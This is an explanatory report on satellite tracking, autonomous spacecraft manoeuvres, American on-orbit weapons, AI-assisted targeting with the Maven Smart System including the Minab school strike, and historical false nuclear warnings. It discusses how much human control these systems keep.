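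The Chinese satellite Shijian-21 shows how much an analyst can infer from tracking data. China launched it in October 2021 and said it would test ways of reducing space debris. On 22 January 2022 it left its usual position during daylight, when telescopes could not follow it. The tracking company ExoAnalytic later found it right beside a dead Chinese navigation satellite, and the two then moved away together. A dead satellite can't raise its own orbit, so its movement was strong evidence that Shijian-21 had taken hold of it. Down To Earth's *The US says it has launched ‘space control weapons’* gives the towing distance as about 2,000 km.

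Tracking data established what had happened, but analysts had to draw on other evidence to decide why.

| Evidence | Servicing or removal | Inspection | Rehearsal for an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the other satellite | The same country or a customer | Often a rival | A rival, or the same country for practice |
| Closest distance | Contact | Usually kilometres or more | Anything from contact to long range |
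| Public notice | Often | Rarely | Unlikely, or misleading |
| Afterwards | The other satellite moves or works longer | The visitor leaves | The visitor may also leave |

The tow fits the first column well, because China moved its own dead satellite out of a crowded orbit, as it had said it might. But the same craft could presumably grip a working satellite, and the episode could also fit the last column. It is best judged as a debris removal that also demonstrated a capability useful in war, and more precise tracking would not change that judgement.

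Some satellite behaviour is harder to explain innocently. In July 2020 a Russian satellite that had earlier separated from its parent craft ejected an object at high speed, which an inspection satellite has no obvious need to do. The United States called it a weapons test. In NDTV's *What Weapon US May Have Put In Space*, the security researcher Juliana Suess says more cautiously that Russian activity "might indicate" the test of a projectile. In March 2025, General Guetlein said Chinese satellites were "practicing dogfighting" in low orbit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). His phrase is a judgement about their purpose. Sensors can observe satellites making coordinated manoeuvres around one another, but an operator would also use such manoeuvres to practise inspection or formation flying.

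### The same test for American satellites

The United States began launching its own geostationary inspection satellites in 2014, under the Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program. An Air Force squadron in Colorado was to handle daily operations of the first two, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schriever Unit Tapped to Control New Satellites*. The program's satellites drift slowly along the geostationary belt and can stop near another satellite that interests their operators.

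In early 2022 one of them, USA 270, approached two newly launched Chinese satellites. The Chinese satellites moved off in opposite directions, and one reached a position with the Sun behind it, where it could get a well-lit view of USA 270. In 2025, two American inspection satellites took up positions on either side of Shijian-21 while it apparently practised docking with another Chinese satellite.

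A Chinese analyst applying the table would find that the other satellite belonged to a rival, that the visitor gave no public notice and that it later left. The middle column fits best, but most of the last one fits too. American officials describe these satellites as surveillance craft, and no public evidence suggests otherwise. China describes Shijian-21 as a debris-removal craft. In both cases an analyst on the other side has to decide how far to trust the owner's explanation, and analysts tend to know far more about their own country's intentions than about a rival's.

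The Space Force also trains for more active operations. A prototype for practising "orbital warfare" was launched in February 2026, according to Task & Purpose (2026). In September, US Space Command ran Apollo Maneuvers, its first exercise of this kind with real satellites, in low, medium and geosynchronous orbits. Another country tracking such an exercise from the ground might see something much like the dogfight Guetlein described.

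### What 99% confidence covers

ExoAnalytic claims 99% confidence "without a human in the loop" for each of the four steps described earlier, from measuring an image to detecting a manoeuvre, but only in geostationary orbit. The company attributes these results to its network of more than 400 telescopes, which lets it update its estimate of a satellite's orbit faster than the satellite changes that orbit. It says in The Space Review that nobody collects enough data to match this performance in other orbits.

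The article doesn't say whether the 99% applies to each measurement, each satellite or each night, which would mean very different things. If all four steps had to succeed once a night for each of 600 satellites, a combined success rate of 96% would leave about 24 satellites with an error each night. Repeated observations could correct many of those errors by morning.

A figure of 99% would be quite good for detecting manoeuvres, because manoeuvres are common. Suppose each of the 600 satellites makes a burn every ten days, and the software catches 99% of burns while raising a false alarm for 1% of the satellites that did nothing. On an average night it would report 59 real burns and 5 false ones, so more than nine in ten reports would be right. Software with the same error rates would be nearly useless for finding hostile approaches, which are so rare that almost every alert would be false.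 ExoAnalytic doesn't claim 99% for identifying intent, and a buyer shouldn't read the figure that way.

The 2022 tow also shows that the number doesn't account for gaps in observation. When daylight hides a satellite, the software has made no mistake in any of the four steps, but the operator still can't see the satellite at the moment that matters most. ExoAnalytic would probably agree, since it mainly argues for more sensors.

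### Satellites that avoid collisions by themselves

Commercial operators have gone much further in letting machines act. For SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite constellation, computers on the ground compare the satellites' predicted paths with the catalogue and send them warnings of close passes. Each satellite then plans and makes its own avoidance burn. People set the level of risk that triggers a burn, but nobody approves each one.

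The risk depends on how close the two objects should pass and how uncertain that distance is. Suppose they would collide if their centres came within *R* = 5 metres of each other, their predicted miss distance is *d* = 200 metres, and the uncertainty is σ = 100 metres in each direction across the path. The chance of a collision is then approximately:

*P* = *R*² / (2σ²) × exp(−*d*² / (2σ²))

This gives a risk of about 1 in 5,900. Many operators move a satellite when the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, so they would move this one. Increasing the miss distance to 400 metres would cut the risk to about 1 in 2.4 million. That takes very little fuel if the satellite starts early. In low orbit, a burn of 1 centimetre per second along the direction of travel shifts the satellite by about 170 metres each time it circles the Earth.

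Poor data can hide a danger. If the uncertainty in this example were 1,000 metres instead of 100, the formula would give a probability of about 1 in 82,000, and a satellite using the usual threshold would not manoeuvre. The probability would be lower only because the objects' positions were less certain.

SpaceX reported 25,299 satellite manoeuvres to the US Federal Communications Commission for the six months to the end of May 2023. For the six months to the end of May 2025, it reported 144,404, or one every 109 seconds. The number rose partly because the constellation grew and partly because SpaceX now moves its satellites in response to much smaller risks.

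Almost all of these burns were unnecessary. If the average risk before each one was 1 in 100,000, the 144,404 burns prevented between one and two collisions. They were still worthwhile, because an unneeded burn uses only a little fuel, while a collision could leave debris in orbit for years. The same ratio of false alarms to real dangers would be intolerable for a weapon. Starlink is strong evidence that satellites can act autonomously on a very large scale, but much weaker evidence on whether they should do so when an error harms someone else.

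Even harmless manoeuvres can worry other operators. In December 2021, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. It said the satellite in the second case was manoeuvring continuously, following a strategy China did not know. The United States replied that neither approach had met its threshold for an emergency warning. Both governments could have been following sensible rules. But when a satellite moves without a person's decision, other operators can't find out in time what it will do next unless its owner shares the plan beforehand.

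### Vehicles that approach by themselves

An autonomous approach vehicle must get close to another object without hitting it. True Anomaly, an American company founded by former military officers, builds one called Jackal for inspection and training. Such a vehicle starts with the target's catalogued orbit, finds the target with its own cameras and then measures its position relative to the target. A single camera measures direction but not distance, so the vehicle may have to change its path to view the target from another angle or, once it is close enough, switch to a laser that measures distance. Designers usually divide the approach into stages separated by safe holding points, where a person or the software can decide whether to continue.

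NASA's DART spacecraft, launched in April 2005 to demonstrate autonomous rendezvous, bumped into the satellite it was meant to approach. (A later NASA mission that struck an asteroid has the same name.) A satellite-navigation receiver on board measured its speed wrongly by about 0.6 metres per second, and the craft wasted fuel correcting errors that the bad data had created. Its collision-avoidance system failed because it relied on the same faulty data, which just before impact put the craft about 130 metres from the satellite and retreating. Controllers could not intervene because DART's designers had given them no way to send it commands in orbit. Nearly four minutes after the collision, the craft detected that its fuel had run out and began the manoeuvres to end its mission. Neither spacecraft suffered serious damage.

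A person with a command link might have stopped the approach, as might a separate sensor by showing that the software had the wrong position. Missile-warning crews want the same kind of independent evidence when they look for radar to confirm an infrared detection.

True Anomaly launched its first two Jackal spacecraft in March 2024, but neither completed the close approaches the company had planned. A month later, the Space Force chose the company for Victus Haze, an exercise in responding to a suspicious satellite at short notice. The service awarded True Anomaly $30 million and the launch company Rocket Lab $32 million. Each was to provide a spacecraft so that one could inspect the other. The planned date later slipped from 2025 to 2026.

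Unlike experiments on a single craft, the exercise tests whether a team can prepare, launch and manoeuvre quickly enough to be useful. But the operators of its two spacecraft are cooperating, even when one craft plays the intruder. They have agreed safety limits and want to avoid a crash. A real intruder might move whenever the inspector came near, as the Chinese satellites did in 2022.

### Satellites that would dodge an attack

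Kelly Hammett, then head of the Space Rapid Capabilities Office, which develops equipment for the Space Force, wants satellites that can detect an attack and defend themselves without human involvement. "We can't have men in the loop", he told a conference in December 2024, because of the speed and scale of the response required.

The software his office was testing at the time, Rapid and Resilient Command and Control, is more modest. It automatically plans a series of manoeuvres. An operator can compare several options, choose one and press a button to send the whole sequence to the satellite, so a person still approves the plan, although not each burn. Hammett said the software had already made contact with experimental satellites in orbit, and he intended to extend it to all the satellites flown by the Space Force's orbital warfare unit.

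Automatic defence is harder than automatic collision avoidance. In collision avoidance, the other object is usually debris or belongs to someone who also wants to avoid a crash, but an opponent can approach a satellite merely to make it move. A geostationary satellite uses about 50 metres per second of manoeuvring capacity a year to hold its position. If each dodge takes 1 metre per second and the return another, 25 false alarms would shorten the satellite's life by a year. Each dodge might also interrupt communications or observation. The opponent would use fuel too, but it would learn how close it could come before the satellite reacted.

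Given the warning times worked out earlier, Hammett's case is strongest for a missile launched from the ground at a satellite that is out of contact, and much weaker for a slow approach. Dodging is also far less serious than firing at another craft, so a designer could reasonably let a satellite move by itself but require a person's approval for anything that would damage or interfere with another craft.

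Smaller crews will increase the need for automation. An official at the National Reconnaissance Office said automation had already cut one crew from about 17 people to three, who run a whole constellation. The Space Development Agency plans autonomous operations for satellites due to start launching in 2030. Three people can supervise a constellation while it works normally, but they may struggle if several satellites signal an attack at once.

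### Weapons already in orbit

On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons". *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026) describes this as the Pentagon's most direct acknowledgement so far of offensive capabilities in space. Meink said he had chosen the phrase carefully. He would not say what the weapons were or whether anyone had tested them, according to *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons* (Stassis, 2026).

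General Douglas Schiess, who now heads the Space Force, said the next day that the weapons can defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association takes this to mean that the United States might use them to disable foreign satellites that help an enemy attack troops on Earth, as well as to protect its own satellites. Two days after Meink's announcement, CNN reported that Russia had given Iran satellite intelligence before a missile attack on an American base in Saudi Arabia. Schiess may have had this kind of support in mind.

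According to West (2026), in *U.S. Weapons in Orbit*, officials have kept details secret, including the number of weapons, their effects, and when and how the United States would use them. Several outside experts think the weapons are most likely jammers, though this is an informed guess. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, pointed out that jammers create no debris and that Russia and China have them, according to Smith (2026), in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*. Bleddyn Bowen of Durham University also thinks a jammer is most likely, but told the BBC that he could not rule out a grappling satellite or one that destroys its target by collision.

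Officials have said almost nothing about how people control American weapons in space. A Space Force spokesperson told ABC News, for *Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space* (2026), that the weapons can serve offensive and defensive purposes "at the direction of combatant commands", the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as space. The statement leaves open whether a person approves each use, how junior that person may be, and what a weapon may do if it loses contact with the ground. A commander could "direct" a weapon by approving a single attack or by switching on an automatic mode for a week.

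The type of weapon affects how much human control is practical. A jammer aimed at a reconnaissance satellite could follow a plan an officer approved hours earlier, because the satellite's passes over a battlefield are predictable. A weapon meant to stop a missile headed for a satellite would leave a person at most a few minutes to decide. If the experts are right about jammers, there is little physical reason to remove people from the decision to use them against known satellites.

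The announcement may also change how other countries judge American satellites. *US admission of orbital weapons seen as landmark moment*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, says China replied that it opposes turning space into a "warzone", and Russia called the deployment a threat to long-term stability. No country is known to have physically attacked another's satellite, the report adds, but rivals may now assume that the undisclosed weapons threaten their satellites. Experts also warned of overt action by China and Russia, according to *US military has ‘on-orbit’ space weapons, Air Force Secretary reveals* (Novelly, 2026).

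That assumption would increase an analyst's estimate of the threat. In the earlier example, an approach raised the chance that a satellite was hostile from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.5 in 1,000. If the announcement led a Chinese analyst to start from 1 in 50 instead, the same approach would raise the chance to about 3 in 100. Software that ranked threats by this estimate would score the American inspection satellite 20 times higher for the same behavior.

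## Finding military targets on Earth in satellite data

Software can label vehicles, ships and aircraft in satellite images far faster than people can, and American forces used it on a large scale in the 2026 war with Iran. In Maven, the best-documented system, a person still confirms each target and orders the strike. Officials have published figures on Maven's speed and number of users, but very little on how often it is wrong.

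### From an image to a nominated target

Reconnaissance satellites carry three main kinds of sensor. Ordinary cameras need daylight and a clear sky. The best commercial ones have pixels about 30 cm wide, so a truck 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide fills nearly 200 of them. At 3 metres per pixel, the same truck fills only two, too few to identify it. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but their images are harder to read. Radio receivers on several satellites can locate a transmitter from small differences in when its signal reaches each one. They may still locate a ship that has switched off its identification beacon if it is using its navigation radar.

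People set the priorities for collection. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses imagery for American forces and intelligence agencies. Its deputy director, Markham (2026), told Congress that NGA staff sit beside military colleagues to weigh competing requests.

A neural network then searches each image and draws a box around anything it recognises, with a label and usually a confidence score. Suppose an army is looking for 20 mobile missile launchers in 100,000 km², and its software finds 90% of them but makes one false detection per 100 km². The analysts receive 18 real detections and 1,000 false ones. One person spending ten seconds on each would need almost three hours to check them all, and by then some launchers would have moved.

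Matching detections across sensors can shrink this list. If a radio receiver locates a launcher to within 3 km and an imaging satellite passes 20 minutes later, the launcher, driving at 50 km per hour, could be anywhere in an area of about 1,200 km², where the software would make about 12 false detections. If the satellite passed after two minutes, the area would be about 70 km², with fewer than one false detection on average. A faster system can therefore be more accurate, as long as both sensors detected the same vehicle.

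The remaining steps turn a detection into a candidate for attack. Software or staff rank the candidates by importance and by how soon they might move. An analyst validates a candidate by confirming what it is and that it has a military use. Staff then nominate it for the commander's target list, where lawyers and officers can object before anyone approves a strike. The table shows how people and software divide this work in known American systems.

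| Step | Automated? | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Partly | Set priorities and settle competing requests |
| Detection | Largely | Review the labels |
| Matching across sensors | Partly | Resolve conflicts between sources |
| Ranking | Partly | Set the priorities and change the order |
| Validation | Little | Confirm the object's identity and military use |
| Nomination and attack | Partly: software compares available weapons | Approve the target, choose the weapon and order the strike |

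### Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. Google, an early contractor, declined to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The data company Palantir became the main industry partner.

The name Maven now covers both NGA Maven, which produces the computer-vision models that detect objects in images, and the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software in which users see those detections on a map, alongside other intelligence, and plan strikes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains this division. In 2022 the Biden administration gave the imagery work to NGA and left the Smart System's licences and text functions with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and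 AI Office. The transfer to NGA took effect in January 2023, according to Poulson's *The next year of AI target analysis*. NGA's part gained formal programme status that November, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023). In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered all oversight of the Smart System to move to the AI office.

The Smart System drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, in 2024. A user can select an object the software has boxed in yellow, compare nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and send the order from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, who runs the AI office, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

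Analysts need some kind of automatic filter. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Keeping up would therefore take about 31,000 analysts, twice NGA's professional workforce.

Large language models let users ask questions about the data in ordinary words and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has done this in the Smart System, but the Pentagon is replacing Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

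Project Maven has spread quickly. A contract in May 2024 extended the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). NATO (2026) announced that its version became fully operational on 22 June 2026. NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, gave the figures in May 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025), and Markham updated them ten months later.

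| Published figure | Who states it |
|---|---|
| 20,000 active users, May 2025 | Whitworth, quoted by Breaking Defense |
| Over 30,000 active users and "millions of detections", March 2026 | Markham |
| Roughly 80,000 users, 2026 | CSIS, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that users double every six months |
| Time to detect an object cut by as much as 80% "in some cases" | Military commands, quoted by Markham |
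| About 20 people matching a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war | An assessment of Army exercises in 2023–24, quoted by CSIS |

The user counts don't fit together well. If the number had doubled every six months from 20,000, it would have passed 60,000 by the time Markham spoke, twice the figure he gave. He may have been counting users of NGA's models while Palantir counted users of its own software. The 80% figure is a best case, which would cut an hour's search to 12 minutes.

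None of these figures measures how often the detections are right. If 95% were correct, a million detections would still include 50,000 errors. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven's successes include improving its models "to meet or exceed" human performance. But an article republished by Argentina's defence university, *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, cites specialists who put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. The article doesn't describe the test. Press reports carried both numbers by early 2024, so they probably refer to older models. CSIS says the system can speed up targeting without sacrificing judgement, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing.

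Greater speed can also leave less time for validation. Whitworth said Army leaders wanted a unit to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work and each decided alone, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That could be enough time to dismiss a false detection in an empty field, but not to find out who uses a building.

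### Following targets that move

A photograph shows where a vehicle was at one moment, and a satellite in low orbit may not return for hours to take another. Radar can measure motion directly, from the shift in the echo's frequency. But the satellite moves at about 7.6 km per second, so parked cars and buildings ahead of it also seem to approach, while those behind seem to recede. With a 5-metre antenna and a 3-centimetre wavelength, the stationary ground within the beam has apparent speeds spread over roughly 45 metres per second. This spread can hide a truck moving at 10 metres per second, though a fast aircraft may still stand out.

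A radar satellite can detect moving vehicles by using two antennas, one behind the other. If they are 2 metres apart, they effectively view the same ground 0.13 milliseconds apart. Stationary ground looks the same to both, so software can subtract it. Between the two views, a truck approaching at 10 metres per second moves 1.3 millimetres, which shortens the echo's round trip by about a twelfth of a wavelength, enough to measure. In an ordinary radar image taken from 700 km away, the same truck would appear about 900 metres from its real position, possibly in a field beside the road.

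Moving-target radar loses a vehicle when it stops, so the satellite network also needs images to find it again. It can also lose track of vehicles when they pass under trees, enter tunnels or mix with traffic. Each satellite in low orbit can follow a truck for about ten minutes, so following it for three hours takes about 18 handovers from one satellite to the next. If each handover keeps the right truck 98% of the time, the chance of still following the right one at the end is about 70%.

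Tracking errors matter for targeting because a track can be used to identify an object. An analyst may label a truck a missile launcher because it came out of a missile garage, even if the latest image is too poor to show what it is. If the software has since confused it with a civilian truck, the civilian truck would be labeled a missile launcher.

The American satellites designed to find these targets are not due to launch until 2028, so nobody outside the programme can yet say how well they will work. Commercial satellites may offer a partial substitute. Poulson reports that at an event in January 2025, an Anthropic product manager wondered whether frequent commercial images could make it possible to follow a tank from factory to battlefield, instead of seeing it "three times a year".

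### Sending a detection instead of an image

A satellite can also run the detection software itself. An uncompressed image of 1,000 km² with 30-centimetre pixels contains about 133 billion bits at 12 bits per pixel and takes more than two minutes to send over a link of one gigabit per second. A message giving an object's type, position, time and score takes a tiny fraction of a second. The European Space Agency tested a simple form of on-board filtering with Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, which used a neural network to discard images that were mostly cloud.

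An analyst who receives only the message can only judge whether it is plausible. A score of 95% doesn't show whether the "launcher" is a crane or whether there is a school beside it. Designers could partly fix this by attaching a small picture. A picture of 200 by 200 pixels covers a square of ground 60 metres on each side and takes about half a millisecond to send over the same link.

The small picture would help an analyst catch false detections but not missed targets. To measure the miss rate, operators would have to download some complete images and search them separately. A satellite that deletes the original image after processing also removes evidence that investigators might need after a mistaken strike.

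### China's reconnaissance and computing satellites

The US Space Force's 2025 threat fact sheet counts more than 510 Chinese satellites capable of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, with cameras, radars and radio receivers. The fact sheet says these satellites make it easier for China to detect American aircraft carriers and other forces, but it doesn't describe how Chinese software and analysts divide the work of finding them in the data.

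Some Chinese satellites take images from much higher orbits. Yaogan-41, launched in December 2023, carries a camera in geostationary orbit. China's state news agency says it is for land surveys, crop estimates and disaster prevention. Clayton Swope of CSIS has estimated its resolution at about 2.5 metres. At that resolution, an aircraft carrier would be about 130 pixels long and a truck no more than three, so the satellite could also follow a fleet continuously in daylight and clear weather.

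Chinese researchers are also moving image processing into orbit. Wuhan University's Luojia-3 01, launched in January 2023, tests on-board processing and fast delivery of images to users' phones. In May 2025, Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute, and the company ADA Space launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation. The developers say that each satellite can perform up to 744 trillion operations a second, and that the satellites carry an AI model with eight billion parameters and share data by laser. They present the project as civilian. The same equipment could be used to look for ships, but the developers' announcements don't show that China's armed forces use it to find targets.

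### Use in war

A correct detection can still lead to a disputed attack, as an early case from Syria shows. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019. It does not say that the data came from a satellite. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. A test of detection accuracy would count the case as a success because there was a vehicle.

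There is strong evidence that satellites have helped find military targets in Ukraine, but less evidence of what AI contributed. A Ukrainian charity bought the use of a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE in August 2022, and Ukrainian officials soon credited it with finding more than 60 armoured vehicles in two days. The New York Times reported in 2024 that American officers in Germany used Maven to find Russian forces and passed information to Ukraine. It later reported that the officers called the locations "points of interest" instead of targets. Neither government has published how many of these locations were found by software or how many were wrong.

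The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, involved far more American strikes. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and later settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS count quoted by Newsmax. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Newsmax how well Maven had performed.

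Many fixed sites were probably on lists that analysts had compiled over years, and software could rank them and match them to weapons without finding anything new, so these numbers don't show that Maven discovered 1,000 targets in a day. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) says it does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

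The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. However, Bloomberg found that the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the death toll at 182. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

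The preliminary military inquiry traced the error to outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, which officers at Central Command had used to create the coordinates, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026) reported that the agency's "target coding" labelled the school building as a military target. An analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

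The targeting databases contained warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. According to sources quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency", which contributed directly to the strike.

Accounts of AI's role in the Iran school strike have changed since the first weeks. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They said the base was probably a fixed target on a list built up over decades, while the military's AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. According to *AI use, faulty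 intel, dated imagery*, the Hindustan Times' summary of the Bloomberg report, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Both accounts could be true. People could have entered the wrong label in the database, and others could later have trusted it because they assumed the software had checked it. Psychologists have studied this kind of over-reliance in experiments. The public reporting does not show that an AI system chose the school as a target. The full investigation might settle how much the reliance on Maven mattered, but as of mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not released it.

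Palantir has since built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, a source told Bloomberg. Some targeting experts also want an automatic check against public sources such as Google Maps. Either might have caught this error, since the school had its own website. But Cohen's sources say that commanders had bypassed existing warnings, so a new alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

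## False alarms and mistaken identifications on record

In the best-documented false warnings of nuclear attack, people worked out within minutes that the warning was wrong, usually by checking it against other sensors. Air-defence crews, with less time and an enemy nearby, have sometimes shot down airliners and friendly aircraft. In some cases they did so because they trusted the weapon system, and in one case they did so even though its data were right. These cases show how errors arise and what can catch them, but they are too few to show how often people get such decisions right.

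### Real objects, wrong labels

On 5 October 1960, days after a new American missile-warning radar began operating at Thule in Greenland, the rising Moon triggered NORAD's highest alarm level, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force account. A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, and the radar sent out dozens more pulses in that time. Its computer could therefore match the echo to a more recent pulse and calculate that the object was only a few thousand kilometres away.

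NORAD's staff dismissed the alarm because the computer gave no predictions of where the supposed missiles would land. The Moon's slow climb would also have shown that it was not a missile. It took 20 minutes to rise from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, while a missile 3,000 km away, climbing at 3 km per second, would have taken about a minute. But the radar might give only 15 minutes' warning of a real attack, so nobody could have waited to see how fast the object rose.

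Other accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the system reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and that sources disagree on whether the staff checked the report calmly or nearly panicked. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" across the continent. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* tells a popular version in which NORAD's deputy commander relaxed on hearing that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Someone may well have asked about Khrushchev, but Ray mentions only the missing impact predictions, which are the better-sourced reason for doubting the alarm.

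The Air Force had specified a radar that would reject meteors and atmospheric effects, but nobody had considered the Moon. Engineers blocked the Moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Later false reports came from electrical interference from passing vehicles and test equipment, and then from satellites and their fragments. The engineers discovered each source of error only after the radar was in use, and each needed its own fix.

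Two later alarms also began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the American west coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, recorded the alarm that day in a memo, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). The object was an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. In March 1980 the sensors correctly detected four missiles that a Soviet submarine force had fired in training near the Kuril Islands, but the projected path of one was too uncertain to rule out an attack. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the area it might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

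On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It flew to about 1,450 km, much higher than earlier rockets from the site, and to Russian radar crews its early path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch by letter weeks before, but the notice had not reached the crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within several minutes, tracking showed that the rocket would come down far from Russia.

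Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. Some treat it as the closest any leader has come to a nuclear decision because of a false alarm. Sceptics suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated, and point out that a single rocket would have been a strange way to start a war. The case is relevant to the proposal to let boost-phase interceptors fire at any rocket that nobody has cleared beforehand. Norway did clear its rocket, but a lost letter could still have led interceptors to destroy it.

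### False data inside the computers

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack because software simulating one had fed data into the live warning display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Newspapers reported that a technician had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls that a distortion and quotes NORAD's commander admitting that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

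Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the warning radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. Brown wrote that officials judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

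The display gave little reason for doubt because programmers had written the test to resemble a real attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says it had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. An experienced officer who judged the attack only by its plausibility might have believed it. Direct feeds from the sensors, which did not pass through the faulty computer, showed that the alarm was false.

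NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test centre for $16 million, according to the GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

A faulty chip worth less than 50 cents caused the next alarms, in June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs the night of 3 June from several documents that don't fully agree.

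| Washington time | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | Telephoned NORAD, according to one account |
| 2:27 | | Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to start their engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | The missiles disappeared | NORAD reported no detections; crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
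| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39–2:40 | Pentagon: 220 intercontinental missiles that had already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference; NORAD judged the data false |
| 2:49–2:51 | | The duty officer called in more senior officials; an airborne command post took off in the Pacific |
| 2:57 | | The conference ended |

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that staff had three reasons to doubt the data: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The senators concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognised the error and prevented any irreversible step. They also defended the order to start the bombers' engines,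 since the bombers would have only minutes to escape a real attack.

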